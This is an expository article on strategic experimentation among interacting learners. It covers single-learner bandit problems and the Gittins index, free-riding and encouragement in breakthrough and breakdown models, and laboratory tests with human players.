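# How groups of interacting learners explore risky options

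## One learner and one risky option

Strategic experimentation is a field of economics and learning theory that studies how several decision-makers deal with the same untested option when each can learn from the others' results. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the examples of health authorities in different jurisdictions deciding how many patients should receive a new drug, and oil companies deciding how much effort to put into an undrilled site. In both cases, someone has to try the option before anyone can know its value. Whoever tries it bears any loss, while the others may benefit from the result.

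A group of interacting learners may try a risky option more or less than a single decision-maker would, and may end up knowing more or less about it. To tell which, we need to know what the single decision-maker would do. Statisticians and economists have worked on that problem since the 1930s and can solve the simplest cases exactly.

### The bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and gets information about an option only by trying it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them can find out which pays best only by playing them. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the problem to Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who posed it in 1933 with medical treatments in mind. The mathematician Herbert Robbins posed it again in 1952, apparently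 unaware of Thompson's work, and the slot-machine name followed in 1956.

In the simplest version, one decision-maker, the learner, chooses between two options. The learner knows the payoff of the safe option but not that of the risky option, so "risky" here means uncertain rather than dangerous. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a favourite restaurant and one that has just opened. Going to the new one may mean a worse dinner tonight, but if it turns out to be better, the diner can go back for years. Using the risky option while its quality is still unknown is called exploration, or experimentation.

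The value of a trial depends on how far it can move the learner's opinion. Suppose a risky option either succeeds (payoff 1) or fails (payoff 0) in each round, with an unknown probability of success. A common way to describe the learner's opinion is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give the expected chance of success as a/(a+b), where each success adds one to a and each failure adds one to b. A learner who starts at (1, 1) regards every success probability as equally likely and expects success half the time. One success raises that estimate to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. A learner who starts at (10, 10) also expects success half the time, but a single result moves the estimate only to 0.52 or 0.48.

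If the learner's opinion about the success probability has mean m and variance w, one success raises the estimate from m to m + w/m. Suppose that the learner may try the risky option once and must then settle on one of the two options for good, and that a payoff one round later counts for a fraction β of a payoff now. The trial is worthwhile if the safe option pays less than m + βw/(1 − β(1 − m)) per round. With β = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.64 for the learner at (1, 1) and 0.52 for the learner at (10, 10). The first learner should therefore try the risky option even if the safe one pays 0.6, although the trial's expected payoff is only 0.5. The amount by which the threshold exceeds m is the value of information, which exists because the learner can keep the risky option after a good result and drop it after a bad one.

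A myopic learner ignores the future and looks only at m. Jacko computed how rules of this kind perform in trials of 120 to 2,400 subjects with two treatments, for four pairs of success rates. Rules that always gave the next subject the treatment with the higher estimated success rate did worse than almost all the others for every pair. They settled on one treatment too quickly, and relatively often on the worse one.

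### The Gittins index

A model with one trial followed by a final choice is too restrictive, because a real learner can stop after any number of trials. With several untested options, the number of possible plans grows very fast, and for decades specialists doubted that the problem had a usable solution. John Gittins found one in the 1970s by assigning each option a single number that depends only on that option.

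Scully and Terenin define the Gittins index, G, by imagining a learner with a single option who may, at any moment, give it up for a guaranteed payoff. The learner does best to continue with the option if the guaranteed payoff is low and to take the payoff at once if it is high. G is the guaranteed payoff at which the two choices are equally good. For a choice between a safe and a risky option, G is the safe payoff at which a learner who takes the future into account is indifferent between the safe option and starting on the risky one. By the Gittins index theorem, a plan is optimal if and only if it always picks an option with the highest current index. The theorem requires that the options are independent, that the learner uses one at a time, and that an option does not change while it is not in use.

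An example from Scully and Terenin shows that looking only one step ahead can lead a learner to open the wrong box first. The learner has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes, each of which costs 1 to open. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. Box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty. The learner may open as many boxes as it likes but keeps the contents of only one. If it could open just one more box, A would be better, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6 for B. But because it can open the second box if the first is empty, it does better to start with B, which gives an expected result of 11.4 against 11.3 for starting with A.

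The index gives the right order for opening the boxes, so the learner doesn't need to compare whole plans. A box's index is the guaranteed prize G at which the expected gain from opening the box just covers the cost. For box A, ½(14 − G) = 1, so G = 12. For box B, ⅕(18 − G) = 1, so G = 13. Box B has the higher index despite its lower chance of success because a failure loses the learner only the cost of opening.

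### Waiting for a breakthrough

Most of the theory about groups of learners uses a continuous-time model, and the version by Keller and colleagues is the easiest to work with. With a single learner, the safe option pays at a steady rate s, and the risky option is either good or bad. A good risky option pays lump sums at random moments, an average of λ per unit of time, which gives an average payoff rate v greater than s. A bad one never pays. The first lump sum, called a breakthrough, therefore proves that the risky option is good, and the learner uses it forever after.

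Let q be the learner's belief, the probability it gives to the risky option being good. While the learner uses this option without success, q falls, because a bad option is more likely than a good one to produce no success. By Bayes' rule, q falls at the rate λq(1 − q). Equivalently, the odds that the option is good shrink by the factor e^(−λt) over a time t of use without success. The safe option gives no information about the risky one, so q does not change while the learner uses the safe option.

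A myopic learner compares the two payoff rates of the moment, vq and s, and stops at q = s/v. A forward-looking learner goes on for longer. At belief q, each unit of time on the risky option costs it s − vq in lost payoff. In return it has a chance λq per unit of time of a breakthrough, after which it will earn v − s more than before for ever. With a discount rate r, that stream is worth (v − s)/r today. Right at the stopping point a further spell of silence does no harm, because the learner was about to leave anyway, so the cutoff is where these two quantities are equal:

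s − vq = q(v − s)/ρ, where ρ = r/λ.

Solving for q gives the single-learner cutoff,

q = ρs / ((ρ + 1)(v − s) + ρs).

The ratio ρ is the learner's discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. If the learner discounts the future at 10% a year and a good option produces a success once in ten years on average, then ρ = 1.

In the running example, s = 1, v = 2 and ρ = 1. The myopic learner stops at a belief of 1/2 and the forward-looking learner at 1/3. At a belief of 1/3, the risky option yields an expected 2/3 per unit of time and the safe option yields 1, so the learner gives up 1/3 by experimenting, which exactly equals the value of the prospect of a breakthrough. Solving the forward-looking learner's stopping condition for the safe payoff gives the Gittins index, G = vq(1 + ρ)/(ρ + q). At a belief of 1/2, the index is 4/3, although the expected payoff rate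 is 1.

Suppose the learner starts at a belief of 1/2 and the option is in fact good. The odds are 1 to 1 at the start and 1 to 2 at the cutoff, so the learner leaves once the lack of successes has halved the odds. That takes ln 2/λ, or about 0.69 of the average waiting time for a success (about seven years if successes come once a decade). A good option produces no success for that long with probability e^(−ln 2), which is 1/2, so the learner abandons a good option half the time. It never learns that the option was good, because it then uses only the safe option and its belief stays at 1/3.

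This learner's expected payoff, averaged over time with discounting, is 1.125, compared with 1 for always choosing the safe option or always choosing the risky one. A learner who knew from the start which option was better would expect 1.5. The difference of 0.375 is the regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. No strategy gives an uninformed learner a smaller regret, so the loss doesn't come from an error of reasoning.

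The chance of abandoning a good option depends heavily on ρ. With s = 1, v = 2 and a starting belief of 1/2, it is ρ/(ρ + 1). If successes come once a year instead of once a decade and the discount rate stays at 10%, ρ falls to 0.1, the cutoff falls to 1/12, and the chance of abandoning a good option falls to 1/11.

Permanent mistakes of this kind also occur outside the breakthrough model. Michael Rothschild found them in 1974 in a study of sellers who experiment with prices. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, showed for a broad class of discounted problems that whichever option an optimal learner is using may, with positive probability, remain its best choice forever. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, reached a similar conclusion for more general control problems: beliefs settle down in the long run, but not always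 on the truth, and complete learning is optimal only in some cases. Jacko points out that the result depends on discounting, which people often miss. In the limit where the future counts as much as the present, the Gittins rule does identify the better option. Likewise, the formula ρ/(ρ + 1) goes to zero as ρ does.

### Good news and bad news

In the breakthrough model, information arrives only as successes, or good news. It can also arrive as bad news, through harmful events called breakdowns, such as a leak at a chemical plant. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) combines the two in one model, in which a good option produces breakthroughs at the rate λ_G and a bad one produces breakdowns at the rate λ_B. Either event reveals whether the option is good. Until one occurs, a single learner's belief q that the option is good changes at the rate −(λ_G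 − λ_B)q(1 − q).

If breakthroughs are more frequent than breakdowns, a period with neither is discouraging, and the learner stops exploring unless a success arrives. If breakdowns are more frequent, such a period is reassuring, and the learner continues exploring unless something goes wrong.

The learner's final mistakes depend on the kind of news. With good news, a learner may try a good option and then drop it. With bad news, a learner who has started never drops a good option, because good options never break down, and drops a bad one after its first breakdown. A learner who is too pessimistic to start can still miss a good option. The accident model applies the bad-news case to several learners using dangerous options, and it needs separate cutoffs.

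### What "learning less" can mean

A claim that a group learns less than one learner can refer to several quantities. The table gives each one for the single learner in the running example, who starts at a belief of 1/2. One unit of time is the average wait for a success from a good option.

| Measure | Single learner, s = 1, v = 2, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Range of beliefs at which anyone tries the option | above 1/3 |
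| Total trials, if no success arrives | 0.69 units of use |
| Trials per learner | the same 0.69 |
| Time until exploration ends, if no success arrives | 0.69 units |
| Chance of a wrong final verdict | 1/2 if the option is good, 1/4 overall |

Keller and colleagues distinguish the amount of experimentation, which is the option's total use over time, from the intensity, which is how much the option is used at a given moment. Without a breakthrough, the amount depends only on the starting belief and the belief at which exploration ends. If two learners shared the 0.69 units equally and saw each other's results, each would do half as much work as one learner alone, and they would finish in half the time. The chance of wrongly abandoning a good option would still be 1/2.

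A lower cutoff widens the range of beliefs at which the learner tries the option, lengthens the trial and reduces the chance of a wrong conclusion. These effects occur together because everyone who decides sees every result. If some results are hidden, a group can run many trials and still reach a poor conclusion.

The number of harms suffered while learning should be recorded separately, because it does not measure how much was learned. A group that never tries a hazardous option suffers no harm from it and knows nothing about it, while a group whose members hide their accidents may suffer the same harm repeatedly and learn little each time. Regret does not measure learning either, because a learner can keep it low while remaining ignorant. Jacko calculated that the optimal plan for a trial of 3,000 subjects loses only about five successes on average compared with always giving the better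 treatment.

### Uncertain options and dangerous ones

The learners in these models are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected payoff and not its spread. This makes them fairly willing to try risky options. In the coin example, the more uncertain option was more attractive at the same expected payoff because the learner could abandon it after a bad result. A learner who dislikes irregular income would value the good option's irregular payoffs at less than their average. If this learner valued an average rate of 2 the same as a steady 1.5, the cutoff in the running example would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

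Other attitudes to loss can lead a learner to choose the risky option for reasons besides exploration. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a loss-averse decision-maker for whom it is optimal to keep switching between options, possibly indefinitely, even when there is nothing left to learn.

Uncertainty and danger are separate properties. Russian roulette with a known number of bullets is dangerous, but playing it teaches nobody anything about the odds. The risky option in the breakthrough model is uncertain but harmless, because a bad one pays nothing while the learner forgoes the safe income. The cases that matter most for safety combine uncertainty and danger, and in them much depends on whether the learner can carry on after the harm. Hörner and Skrzypacz treat a breakdown as a fixed cost, after which the learner returns to the safe option,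 poorer but better informed. If the harm destroys the learner or takes away its ability to choose again, the learner cannot use the information.

In a variant of the running example, the bad option pays 2, like the good one, until, at rate λ, it causes an event that permanently ends all payoffs. The learner grows more confident the longer it goes without this event, so once it starts using the option it never wants to stop. It therefore chooses between using the option for ever and never using it. With s = 1 and ρ = 1, it starts at any belief above zero. Lowering ρ to 0.1 makes the learner more patient and raises the cutoff to 0.45, because a patient learner gives more weight to the future payoffs it could lose. In the breakthrough model, the same change lowered the cutoff from 1/3 to 1/12, because a patient learner gives more weight to the later benefits of what it finds.

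A harm can also stop the learning even when the learner survives. Jacko mentions that the designer of a clinical trial may have to allow for an unplanned halt on safety grounds. The patients and doctors are still there, but no further results come in, so the verdict on the drug rests on the data collected before the halt.

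## Free-riding when every result is public

When several learners face the same risky option and can see each other's results, each trial informs all of them. The information is a public good because one learner's use of it leaves no less for the others, and nobody can keep them from using it. People tend to supply too little of a public good because whoever provides it gets only part of the benefit.

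Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the bandit problem to many learners and found two opposing effects. Free-riding reduces exploration because each learner can use the information from the others' exploration. The encouragement effect increases it because a learner's results may lead the others to explore sooner, and the learner can then learn from what they find.

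In Bolton and Harris's model, the risky option pays a continuous income that fluctuates randomly around an unknown average. Good and bad news arrives constantly in small amounts, so the shared belief moves up and down in tiny steps. This makes the model hard to solve, and in the 1999 paper they solved only for symmetric equilibria, in which all learners follow the same rule. The breakthrough model is easier to solve, and Keller and colleagues used it to work out exactly how much exploration free-riding prevents.

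### What a cooperating group would do

In the version with N learners, each has its own copy of the choice between a safe and a risky option. The risky options are either all good or all bad, but successes come to each learner independently. Each learner can also divide its effort between the two options. Because everyone sees every action and every success, all learners hold the same belief q. If together they put K units of effort into the risky option, q falls at the rate Kλq(1 − q) until someone succeeds. At any given q, it therefore falls twice as fast with two learners at full effort as with one. The first success by anyone raises q to 1 for all learners.

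Suppose the learners want to maximise their average payoff. A unit of effort on the risky option costs s − vq, as it did for one learner, and brings a chance λq of a breakthrough. But the breakthrough now benefits all N learners, each of whom gains a stream of income worth (v − s)/r. The group should stop when cost and total benefit are equal:

s − vq = Nq(v − s)/ρ.

Solving for q gives the efficient cutoff,

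q = ρs / ((ρ + N)(v − s) + ρs).

This is the single-learner formula with ρ/N in place of ρ, so adding cooperating learners has the same effect on the cutoff as making one learner more patient. In the running example (s = 1, v = 2, ρ = 1), the cutoff is 1/4 for two learners and 1/12 for ten, the same as for the patient single learner with ρ = 0.1.

If learners start with a belief of 1/2 that the risky option is good, a learner alone abandons a good option with probability 1/2. That probability falls to 1/3 for two cooperating learners and 1/11 for ten. Cooperating learners also finish sooner, because under the efficient plan everyone explores at full effort until the belief reaches the cutoff.

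### What self-interested learners do

Now suppose each learner cares only about its own payoff. At a belief of 1/4, where a cooperating pair would stop, a learner that explores gives up 1/2 in payoff per unit of time and brings each of the two learners a benefit worth 1/4. The pair breaks even, but the explorer loses 1/2 and gains only 1/4, so it would have switched to the safe option earlier. Keller and colleagues proved that for this reason no Markov equilibrium is efficient.

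They also found that the game has exactly one symmetric Markov equilibrium. In it, exploration ends at the single-learner cutoff, which is 1/3 in the running example, however many learners there are. At that belief, the private benefit of a possible breakthrough equals what a learner gives up to look for it, so no learner is willing to continue below it. If exploration ended at a higher belief, a learner would gain by continuing alone.

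Free-riding also slows exploration down before it ends. At a belief of 0.4 in the running example, a learner does better to explore if nobody else is exploring, but to take the safe payoff and wait if another learner is exploring at full effort. In the symmetric equilibrium, each learner puts a share k of its effort into the risky option, and k is just large enough to make the others indifferent between their two options. Let W be a learner's expected payoff at such a belief. A learner that uses only the safe option gets s, plus the benefit of the others' effort, which totals (N − 1)k. Indifference means that each unit of this effort is worth exactly what it costs, s − vq. Therefore W = s + (N − 1)k(s − vq), and

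k = (W − s) / ((N − 1)(s − vq)).

In the running example, W = 3q − (1 − q) ln(2q/(1 − q)). Two learners who start at a belief of 1/2 explore at full effort until the belief falls to 0.456. After that, each devotes 79% of its effort to the risky option at a belief of 0.45, 14% at 0.40 and less than 2% at 0.36. Their effort falls so fast that the belief approaches 1/3 but never reaches it. A single learner would finish its trial in 0.69 units of time, by which point the pair has used the risky option for only about 0.46 units in total.

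Larger groups are even slower in this range. W does not depend on N, so the learners' total effort, Nk, is proportional to N/(N − 1), which falls as the group grows. At a belief of 0.40, two learners together put 0.27 units of effort into the risky option, while ten together put in 0.15. The ten start faster, but they begin to hold back at a belief of 0.492.

The table compares these outcomes for a starting belief of 1/2. Total trials and time are for the case in which no success arrives.

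| Learners | Exploration ends at | Total trials | Time until it ends | Chance of missing a good option | Expected payoff per learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 1.13 |
| Two, cooperating | 1/4 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1/3 | 1.19 |
| Two, symmetric equilibrium | 1/3 | 0.69 | no end, ever slower | 1/2 | 1.15 |
| Ten, cooperating | 1/12 | 2.40 | 0.24 | 1/11 | 1.36 |
| Ten, symmetric equilibrium | 1/3 | 0.69 | no end, ever slower | 1/2 | 1.15 |

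A self-interested group therefore eventually learns as much as one learner would, which is less than it should, and takes longer than necessary. Its members are still better off than they would be alone because they share the burden of the same trial. But nearly all of this gain comes with the second learner. Going from two learners to ten raises the payoff by less than 0.01 in equilibrium, compared with 0.17 under cooperation.

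### Why encouragement can vanish

The group in this model never explores below the single-learner cutoff, so there is no sign of Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect. Keller and colleagues explain that the effect requires a learner's exploration to make the others more likely to explore later, and their later exploration to be useful to that learner. In the breakthrough model, only a success makes the others more willing to explore. But a success also proves that the option is good, so nobody has anything left to learn from anyone else.

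In 2010, Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady studied a model in which a bad risky option also produces occasional successes, though fewer than a good one. A success therefore makes learners more confident that the option is good but doesn't prove it. A learner who has a success can draw the others back into exploring and still learn from their results. This restores the encouragement effect, and in the symmetric equilibrium the group continues to explore at beliefs where a single learner would stop.

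The encouragement effect can be very small. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2020), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, give an example with five learners in which a bad option succeeds one-fifth as often as a good one. A single learner stops exploring at a belief of 0.455, the five learners stop at 0.450, and the efficient cutoff is 0.270. Encouragement therefore closes about 3% of the gap between the single-learner and efficient cutoffs. Private results can produce a different kind of encouragement. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, found that private results never lead to less exploration than public ones.

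### Taking turns

Learners can avoid much of the delay by taking turns, because one full-time explorer finishes the trial faster than two learners who both hold back. At intermediate beliefs, a learner wants to explore only when nobody else does, so it is an equilibrium for one to explore while the other waits.

However, the same learner cannot do all the exploring. The one that waits gets information without exploring, so it has better prospects, and in this model a learner with better prospects is more willing to explore. If one learner waited throughout, then at some beliefs it would prefer to explore regardless of what its partner did, and its partner would then prefer to rest. Keller and colleagues showed that the two must therefore swap roles at least once, and that no Markov equilibrium exists in which every learner explores above one cutoff belief and stops below it.

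In the running example, the most unequal of these equilibria for two learners, A and B, begins with both exploring from a belief of 1/2 down to 0.458. B then explores alone down to 0.436, and A explores alone from there to 1/3. If no success arrives, the trial ends after 0.61 units of time, slightly sooner than a single learner's would. B spends less time exploring alone and expects a payoff of 1.19, while A expects 1.14. Their average of 1.17 is higher than the 1.15 of the symmetric equilibrium, although A gets slightly less than that. Keller and colleagues found that sharing the burden more equally raises the average further.

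If the learners swap roles a finite number of times, turn-taking changes how fast they learn but not how much. Whoever takes the last turn is in the same position as a lone learner, so it stops at 1/3. With infinitely many, ever shorter turns, there is no last turn. The group can then get close to the efficient amount of exploration, because if one learner skips its turn, the belief stays too high for the other to start its own. This solution requires time to be continuous. Hörner and colleagues point out that it has no equivalent when learners act at separate moments, as real learners do.

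Differences between learners can determine who explores first. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, gave two learners different technologies for exploring the risky option. All Markov equilibria of their game lead to the same amount of exploration, but in some the exploration happens faster. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) instead gave the learners safe options of different value. If the difference is large enough, an equilibrium exists in which each learner has a single cutoff, and the one with the better safe option explores less. Das and his coauthors suggest this is one reason new technologies often come from startups rather than market leaders, who have more to lose by trying something else.

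### Punishing a learner who stops exploring

In a Markov equilibrium, what learners do depends only on the current belief, so they can't respond to past free-riding. Hörner and colleagues let behaviour depend on everything that has happened. Their learners can then follow a rule such as "we all explore until someone stops, and then we all stop". Under this rule, a learner that stops exploring also loses the information it would have got from the others.

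The threat to stop exploring can restore efficiency only if stopping deprives the free-rider of something and no one would want to keep exploring alone once everyone else has stopped. Whether both conditions can be met depends on how news arrives.

If payoffs fluctuate continuously, as in Bolton and Harris's model, the threat that the others will stop exploring is fully effective. When the belief is just above the efficient cutoff, there is always a good chance that it will rise slightly and make further joint exploration worthwhile. A free-rider would lose that prospect. The belief also remains well below the single-learner cutoff, so the free-rider would not want to continue alone after the others stop. As the time between decisions becomes very short, the best equilibrium approaches the efficient outcome.

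When news arrives as occasional successes, the group can reach efficiency only if a success at the efficient cutoff leaves the belief at or below the single-learner cutoff. In the example with five learners, a success at the efficient cutoff of 0.270 raises the belief to about 0.65, far above the single-learner cutoff of 0.455. A learner would then explore even if the others refused to, so their threat to stop exploring is a much weaker deterrent. In the best equilibrium, learners stop exploring at a belief of 0.399, which is better than 0.450 but still far above 0.270.

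If one success proves that the risky option is good, the threat of punishment cannot extend exploration. It doesn't deter a learner from stopping just above the cutoff, because if nobody has a success, everyone was about to stop anyway, and if somebody does, everyone will use the good option forever regardless of any threat. The best equilibrium therefore still ends exploration at the single-learner cutoff, but all the learners can now explore at full effort until they reach it. In the running example, two learners finish exploring in 0.35 units of time and expect a payoff of 1.18, close to the 1.19 they would get by cooperating, although they still abandon a good option half the time.

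These results show what learners could achieve, but the same games have much worse equilibria. In the worst of them, the average payoff is no higher than a single learner would get alone. The good outcomes require learners to see every action as well as every result, and to revise their choices at short intervals. The proofs do not cover options that reveal their quality through breakdowns.

### Tests with people

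The theory assumes that learners update their beliefs correctly, understand the value of information and anticipate what the others will do. Economists have tested these assumptions in the laboratory, where they can set the payoffs and know what a perfectly rational player would choose.

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) had 52 people each play 20 rounds of a two-player, two-period game. In each period, a player chose between a fixed payment and three draws from an urn with 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Each red ball paid $5. Players saw the results of any first-period draws, including their partner's, before they chose again. With only two periods, nobody could explore in order to encourage their partner to explore later, so the design isolates free-riding.

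The fixed payment was $4, $8 or $12, and each player with $8 had a partner with either $4 or $12. Players knew both amounts. Three draws pay $7.50 on average, so a $4 player should draw in the first period whatever the partner does. A $12 player should take the fixed payment, because drawing pays $4.50 less on average and only six reds in six draws would make the urn the better choice in the second period.

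The $8 player's best choice depends on whether the partner draws. Drawing in the first period costs this player 50 cents on average. If the partner doesn't draw, the information from three draws raises the player's expected second-period payoff by $1.25, so the player should draw. If the partner does draw, the player sees those three results anyway, and three more would add only about 14 cents, so the player should take the fixed payment.

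| Player's fixed payment | Partner's fixed payment | Predicted first choice | Players who drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | draw | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | don't draw | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | draw | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | don't draw | 2% |

The $8 players drew less than half as often when they could expect their partner to draw for them, which is good evidence of free-riding. But more than half of them also failed to draw when their partner was almost certain not to. These players had nobody to free-ride on, so Boyce and colleagues conclude that they undervalued the information. As a result, about half of these pairs entered the second period knowing nothing about the urn. Mistakes cost the $8 players less than a dollar, which may explain some of the errors. *Bandits in the lab*, a later experiment, points out that Boyce and colleagues did not tell players how likely each mixture of balls was, so a dislike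 of unknown odds could also have kept people from drawing.

Grosse (2010), in *Experimenting with Strategic Experimentation*, varied how many other people's results each player could see. Players in this study, at the University of Jena, had one safe and two risky options. Group size affected risk-taking broadly as the theory predicts. But when some players in a network had more neighbours than others, behaviour departed substantially from equilibrium. Players reacted to changes among their direct neighbours but failed to take proper account of their own position in the network. Equilibrium play is harder to work out in such networks because a player has to consider what their neighbours can learn from neighbours of their own.

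*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) is the closest test of the breakthrough model. In the experiment, 100 students in Sydney each played six games in groups of two or three. The safe option gave 10 points a second. A good risky option gave 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, a bad one gave nothing, and the two were equally likely. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which gave players the same reason to hurry as a discount rate would. With these numbers, a single learner should stop using the risky option when their belief that it is good falls to 0.233, while the efficient cutoff is 0.103 for two players and 0.054 for three.

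In half of the groups, all members had a risky option of the same quality and could learn from each other's results. In the other half, the control groups, each member's risky option had its own randomly drawn quality, so members could see each other's results but had nothing to learn from them. Because the random events were the same in both halves, comparing them shows how shared information affects behaviour.

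Players who could learn from each other spent 59% of their time on the risky option in pairs and 54% in groups of three, compared with 82% and 84% in the control groups. Some of this difference is not due to free-riding, because people who see more failures become pessimistic sooner. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared players with the same beliefs, in the range just above the single-learner cutoff where the theory predicts free-riding. In that range, players who could learn from each other spent 51% of their time on the risky option in both group sizes, compared with 78% in the controls.

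Players with shared information also explored less at more optimistic beliefs, where everyone should explore whatever the others do. Exploration rates there were 68% for pairs and 63% for groups of three, against 90% and 93% in the controls. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a general tendency to explore less in a group. Hoelzemann and Klein checked whether the difference from the controls was larger in the range where players gain by free-riding. It was for pairs, at the 5% significance level, but they found no significant difference for groups of three.

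The players' behaviour looked more like turn-taking than like the efficient use of threats. In pairs with shared information, exactly one person was exploring for 63% of the time before the first success, compared with 20% in the control. In groups of three, the figures were 50% and 8%. Only about three in ten players with shared information explored up to some point and then stopped for good, as the best equilibrium of Hörner and colleagues requires, compared with about eight in ten control players. The players had little reason to look for that equilibrium, because it would have raised a pair's expected payoff by only about 10 points per person over turn-taking, out of some 1,700. Turn-taking already offered about 70% of the gain from full cooperation over playing alone.

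Each person in these groups explored less than a person alone, but the groups explored more in total. At the beliefs where players gain by free-riding, group members explored 51% of the time, while control players, who played alone, explored 78% of the time. On average, about one member of a pair and 1.5 members of a group of three were therefore exploring at any moment. Average payoffs were also higher with shared information, by 20% in pairs and 45% in groups of three, although the difference for pairs was only weakly significant.

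People also kept exploring past the point where, in theory, they should stop. Only two of the six games went on long enough without a success to take players below the single-learner cutoff, where a self-interested player should never explore. Below it, control players still spent 66% to 76% of their time on the risky option. Players with shared information spent less, 33% to 51%, so Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, in line with the breakthrough model. But even with shared information, about one person per group was still exploring at beliefs where nobody explores in the symmetric equilibrium.

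## Options whose danger shows only through accidents

In the breakthrough model, learners wait for a success and give up if none arrives. Many hazardous technologies instead perform well from the first day, and users discover the danger only when something goes wrong. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of aircraft makers that tried to replace nickel-cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After several incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

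Keller and Rady replaced the successes in the breakthrough model with costly breakdowns. The encouragement effect, which was absent from the breakthrough model, is always present when news comes as breakdowns, so the results are not a mirror image of the earlier ones.

### Deciding whether to start

Learners in this model want to keep their costs low. The safe option costs s per unit of time. In the simplest version, a good risky option costs nothing, while a bad one causes accidents at an average rate λ. These accidents cost an average of v per unit of time, which is more than s. As before, all the learners' risky options are of the same quality, and everyone sees all actions and results. The size of an accident gives no information about the option.

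One accident proves that the option is bad, and everybody returns to the safe option permanently. As long as no accident happens, the belief q that the option is good rises at the rate Kλq(1 − q), where K is the learners' total effort on the risky option.

A learner that has a reason to start therefore has an even better reason to continue, as long as nothing goes wrong. Its decision is whether to start at all. Suppose that N cooperating learners start together at full effort. If the option is good, each of them saves s for ever. If it is bad, each pays an average of v − s more than before until the first accident, which comes at the rate Nλ. With discounting, this temporary loss is worth a fraction ρ/(ρ + N) of a permanent one. The group should start if the expected saving is at least as large as the expected loss, so the cutoff is where

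qs = (1 − q)(v − s)ρ/(ρ + N).

Solving for q gives

q = ρ(v − s) / ((ρ + N)s + ρ(v − s)).

This example again uses s = 1, v = 2 and ρ = 1, and the unit of time is the average wait for an accident when one learner uses a bad option full-time. The cutoff is 1/3 for one learner, 1/4 for two and 1/12 for ten, as in the breakthrough example. The cutoffs match because both formulas depend in the same way on what a learner gains from a good option and loses on a bad one, and in both examples the gain and the loss are 1.

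However, the cutoff is now the belief at which exploration begins, rather than ends. A lone learner at a belief of 0.30 never tries the option, so it never finds out about it. A learner at 0.34 starts trying it, and its final verdict then cannot be wrong.

To find cutoffs, economists often use a property called smooth pasting, which means that the value of the learner's best plan joins the value of the safe option without a kink. Smooth pasting holds in the breakthrough model because a learner that explores for a moment too long drifts into the range where it should stop, so the extra moment makes little difference. It fails in the accident model, where exploration without an accident moves the belief away from the range where the learner should stay with the safe option. The learner's expected cost is 1 up to a belief q of 1/3 and then falls along the straight line 1.5(1 − q), with a kink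 where the two meet. Keller and Rady showed that smooth pasting fails in the same way for cooperating groups and in equilibrium.

### Why other learners encourage exploration

Keller and Rady found exactly one symmetric Markov equilibrium when each learner cares only about its own costs. In it, the two learners in the running example explore at full effort when their belief is 2/5 or higher. Between about 0.284 and 2/5, each would rather let the other explore, so both put only part of their effort into the risky option. Below about 0.284, neither explores.

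The amount of effort in the middle range follows from indifference, as it did in the breakthrough model. If W is a learner's expected cost, each learner's share of effort on the risky option is

k = (s − W) / ((N − 1)(v(1 − q) − s)).

For two learners in the example, W = 2 − 3q + q ln(3q/(2(1 − q))). They start using the risky option at a belief of 0.284, where W equals 1, the cost of the safe option. Each puts 8% of its effort into the risky option at a belief of 0.30, 42% at 0.35 and all of it at 0.40.

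A lone learner would not start exploring until its belief reached 1/3, so having a partner widens the range of beliefs at which someone explores. At a belief of 0.30, a learner that had to continue alone would expect to lose more from exploring than it gained. But if it has a partner and explores without anything going wrong, both learners become more confident and the partner puts in more effort, which gives the first learner information it did not have to produce. Keller and Rady proved that this encouragement effect occurs with any number of learners, whether they all follow the same rule or take turns.

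In the breakthrough model, only a success could make a partner more willing to explore, and a success left nothing more to learn. In the accident model, a period without an accident makes the partner more willing to explore while it is still uncertain whether the option is dangerous. Keller and Rady call the absence of an accident inconclusive good news, which also produces encouragement in their 2010 model of inconclusive successes.

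Free-riding still slows the learners down. Two self-interested learners who start at a belief of 0.30 take about 0.76 units of time to reach 0.40 if no accident occurs, while a cooperating pair takes 0.22. When their belief is between 1/3 and about 0.36, the two self-interested learners together put less effort into the risky option than one learner would alone. The table gives the results for different group sizes.

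| Learners | Exploration begins at | Full effort from | Expected cost per learner at a belief of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Two, cooperating | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.93 |
| Two, symmetric equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.400 | 0.97 |
| Ten, cooperating | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.76 |
| Ten, symmetric equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.476 | 0.87 |

Unlike in the breakthrough model, a larger self-interested group is willing to start exploring at more pessimistic beliefs. But in the example, the cutoff belief for starting never falls below about 0.241, however many learners there are, whereas the efficient cutoff falls towards zero as the group grows.

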